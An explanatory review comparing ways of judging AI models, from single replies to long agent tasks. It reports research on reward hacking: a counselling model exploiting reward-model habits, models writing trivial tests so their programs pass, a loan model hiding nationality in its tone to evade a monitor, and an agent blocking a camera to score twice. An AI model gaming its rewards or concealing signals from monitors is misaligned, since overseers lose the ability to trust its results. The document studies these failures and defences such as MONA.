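For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected more than 32,000 human judgements of conversations that mix text and images. People rated each turn and then the conversation as a whole. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. A developer who replaces human judges with AI to save money may therefore judge whole conversations less accurately.

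Chen and colleagues also found conversations whose individual turns scored well even though the model had drifted from what the user wanted and left out crucial steps. This is a reason to judge whole conversations, since those judgements contain information that turn ratings miss. But conversation-level judgements are harder to learn from. When Chen and colleagues trained models to predict human preferences, turn-level judgements worked better.

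Part of the difficulty is identifying which turn improved the result. Suppose a clarifying question raises the chance of solving a problem from 50% to 55%. A developer would need about 1,560 conversations with the question and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect from final results at the 5% significance level.

A judge that reads the whole record can sometimes find the cause of a failure directly. In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on long tasks such as calling a series of software functions. When an agent failed, a copy of the model read the complete record, picked out up to three steps that had contributed to the failure, and wrote advice about each. The researchers then trained the agent to act at those steps as it would have with the advice.

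| Training of a four-billion-parameter model | Function calling | Using apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Reward for the final result | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback on every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Hindsight feedback on selected steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

The percentages are average success rates. Feedback on every turn relied on the immediate result of each action, so it could miss a mistake that did harm only several turns later. The same advice also helped an agent more when the researchers gave it just before the mistake instead of at the start of the task, with a gain in function calling of 8.7 percentage points instead of 2.7.

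These results suggest that a developer can look at the whole task and still train on individual steps. However, in these experiments a computer could check whether the agents had succeeded. With advice or therapy, the model used to find mistakes would first have to detect that the conversation had gone badly.

Rastogi and colleagues' method avoids some of this tracing because it uses long-term feedback only to choose among policies. Chatbot developers could use that feedback to set how varied the replies should be, but it can correct only faults that this setting affects.

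### Longer conversations with the same reward model

Training on longer conversations doesn't help much if the reward still comes from a faulty judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. The reward model's score kept rising during training, but the trained model's score on a separate test of whole conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39 by the end.

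The counsellor had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then trained a model on several turns of conversation with a simulated user, and this didn't prevent reward hacking either. Adding a second model helped in both cases. It read batches of replies during training, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote penalties for them. In the original counselling experiment, this raised the final test score from about 3.39 to 3.84. The second model could detect repetition because it compared replies from different conversations, which a judge of one conversation can't do, however long the conversation is.

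### Asking users again

Real users can supply hindsight without a simulation if somebody asks them at the right time. The randomised trials described earlier followed up on a fixed schedule, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that waits for a relevant event before following up. It detects chatbot conversations on nine topics, including shopping, travel and job applications, and asks the user to rate them. If the user later receives a hotel confirmation, for example, BITE asks whether the conversation influenced the booking and whether the user would now rate the conversation differently.

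Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most. Most changes in trust were downward, and people usually attributed them to checking the advice or looking at their options again, not to the passage of time.

With only eight participants, this result shows little except that the method can work. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and each person gave six kinds of rating. If the six were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result by luck.

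BITE also collects more responses from people who did something detectable. A traveller who ignored the advice and stayed at home would receive no booking confirmation, so nothing would trigger the second question. A booking also doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the decision.

BITE has to monitor browsing and email to recognise a relevant event, which reveals far more about a person than a thumbs up does. It keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks for permission to share it only when an event occurs. The request shows the period covered, from the conversation to the event, and the extension uploads nothing outside it. Asking permission gives users control, but it can make the data less representative because people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

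### Agents that work for weeks

Some AI agents now run for weeks, so a judge needs to know whether they acted at the right time as well as whether each action was good. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying several weeks of real news, market prices and social media on a simulated clock, showing the agent only what was public at each moment. A computer then compares the agent's actions with what really happened, so the developer doesn't have to wait for real outcomes.

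In one of the eight tasks, the agent watches a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and must send an alert before important news moves the price. In another, it must report that a controversy is over, but loses credit for doing so too early. The same alert can therefore be useful or worthless depending on when the agent sends it, and a judge who read only the text couldn't tell which.

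Some failures produced no output to judge. In two tasks that required a web browser, agents that chose how long to sleep between actions sometimes skipped whole days of work. In a forecasting task, agents that woke on a schedule kept moving their predictions towards certainty. Each small revision might have seemed reasonable, but the revisions together produced many confident, wrong forecasts.

Long tests are noisy. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or waking method. An agent that forgets its instructions early can spoil a whole run. A developer who compared two agents on one run each could easily pick the worse one, so each agent needs several runs, each lasting several weeks.

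The agents could also learn from results. In one version, three agents ran in parallel, and each day the system used the actions of whichever had done best so far. This reduced the damage when an agent started with a poor strategy and stuck to it. Because this method compares policies by their past results, nobody has to work out which output was at fault.

The replayed world doesn't react to the agent. An alert can't move the market, and the agent can't persuade a journalist to write a story that makes its forecast come true. This keeps the scoring fair, but the test therefore can't show whether an agent would manipulate the results it is judged on.

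### The case against rewarding results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of manipulation the main danger. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a strategy that wins is a good one even if nobody understands it. Most tasks have no such definition, so when a strategy that nobody understands scores well, the overseer may be unable to tell whether it is a discovery or exploits a flaw in the reward.

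They are particularly concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent follows an unwanted strategy and needs at least two of its steps to get the high reward. For example, an early step can disable a check that would have caught a later one.

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. It ignores all later rewards, and the overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only the steps the overseer expects to help.

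Like the proposals to train on judges' advantage estimates, MONA relies on raters to foresee the later effects of each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect forecasts would lead to the best policy, and that forecasts based on how an expert would continue lead to a policy at least as good as the expert's. They measure performance by the reward, so their proofs don't show that the policy is good if the reward is flawed.

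### Three tests of MONA

In the first test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote a program. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mostly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the program's reward influence how the model wrote the tests. The measured reward was lower, but the programs were much better.

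To see why, suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, while the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The experiment gave test-writing a tenth of the weight of programming, so ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial ones with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. MONA credits both with 0.09. This gives the model no reason to prefer either kind, so the result depends partly on its existing habits. An overseer who also considered coverage would score the thorough tests higher.

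In the second test, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and with concern when the applicant was English. The monitor did not detect this, but the decisions changed when the researchers changed the nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

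The third test was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera's view can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA's agent didn't. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with very inaccurate forecasts, the researchers could find a planning distance long enough for the task but too short for obstructing the camera.

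### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of the loan test in which approval depended on an outcome. The model rewrote an application, and a second model that didn't change during training then decided on the loan. The success of that decision determined the approval for the rewrite. The first model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues take this as an example of what can go wrong with hindsight feedback like that of Liang and colleagues.

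The two sets of results are compatible because hindsight corrects a judge's false expectations but not a bad measure of success. In the shopping task, the outcome was a fact about a television that the chatbot couldn't change, and honest advice led to better purchases. In the loan task, the outcome came from biased records, so a policy of discriminating scored best.

More accurate forecasts can make a bad measure more harmful. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast the reward in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden signals of nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the discrimination without knowing it. The safest option Farquhar and colleagues describe is to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. But that rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out.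 They expect it will often be better to judge how useful the step looks if the agent continues the task, since people can usually assess a plan more easily than produce one.

MONA also can't prevent an unwanted step that earns a high reward by itself, such as a flattering reply. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to divide a task into steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a small step. MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacking, so an agent could still stumble on such a strategy or have learned it elsewhere.

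The main drawback is lower performance. An agent trained this way would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose faults developers could probably still detect and fix. They recommended it for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to find them.

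In the grid world, the researchers could calculate the forecasts from a policy they knew to be good. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced these forecasts with the predictions of two trained classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking.

| Training in the grid world | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
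| MONA with calculated forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval didn't hack, but it also mostly failed at the task, so it may have lacked the skill to block the camera. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and longer training might bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking or both. His classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacking, whereas MONA's main advantage is that nobody has to recognise the hack.

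### Choosing what to judge

The approaches differ in more than how much of the future they include.

| What the judge rates | Delay | Main source of noise | Finding the cause | Private data needed | Main opening for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, immediately | Seconds | First impressions | Easy | The exchange | Pleasing the judge |
| A whole conversation | Minutes to hours | Many turns in one rating | Hard without a full review | The conversation | Steering the user over several turns |
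| A simulated outcome | Computing time | Errors in the simulation | Fairly easy for one decision | Little, if the users are simulated | Advice that the simulation overrates |
| A real outcome | Days to months | Everything else in the user's life | Very hard | Later behaviour or follow-up answers | Influencing the outcome or the user's view of it |
| A step, by forecast | Time to make the forecast | The overseer's mistakes | Easy | The record so far | Steps that impress the overseer |

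A developer should choose based on which fault is more likely. A shopping chatbot can raise false hopes in one reply, which MONA wouldn't prevent, and it has little power over whether a television has the right resolution, so hindsight suits it well. An agent that writes its own tests or controls its own camera can change the evidence the developer uses to judge success. Rewarding that agent's final results is riskier, and using a forecast for each step is safer if the overseer understands the work.

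A developer can also train a model on immediate judgements or forecasts and use later results only to test it. The model then gets no reward for manipulating the later results, so they remain a more independent check, at least until the developer has used them to choose between many versions. Testing also takes much less data than training. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot for each task, but testing each chatbot with 100 people was enough to show that most of one chatbot's buyers had regrets.
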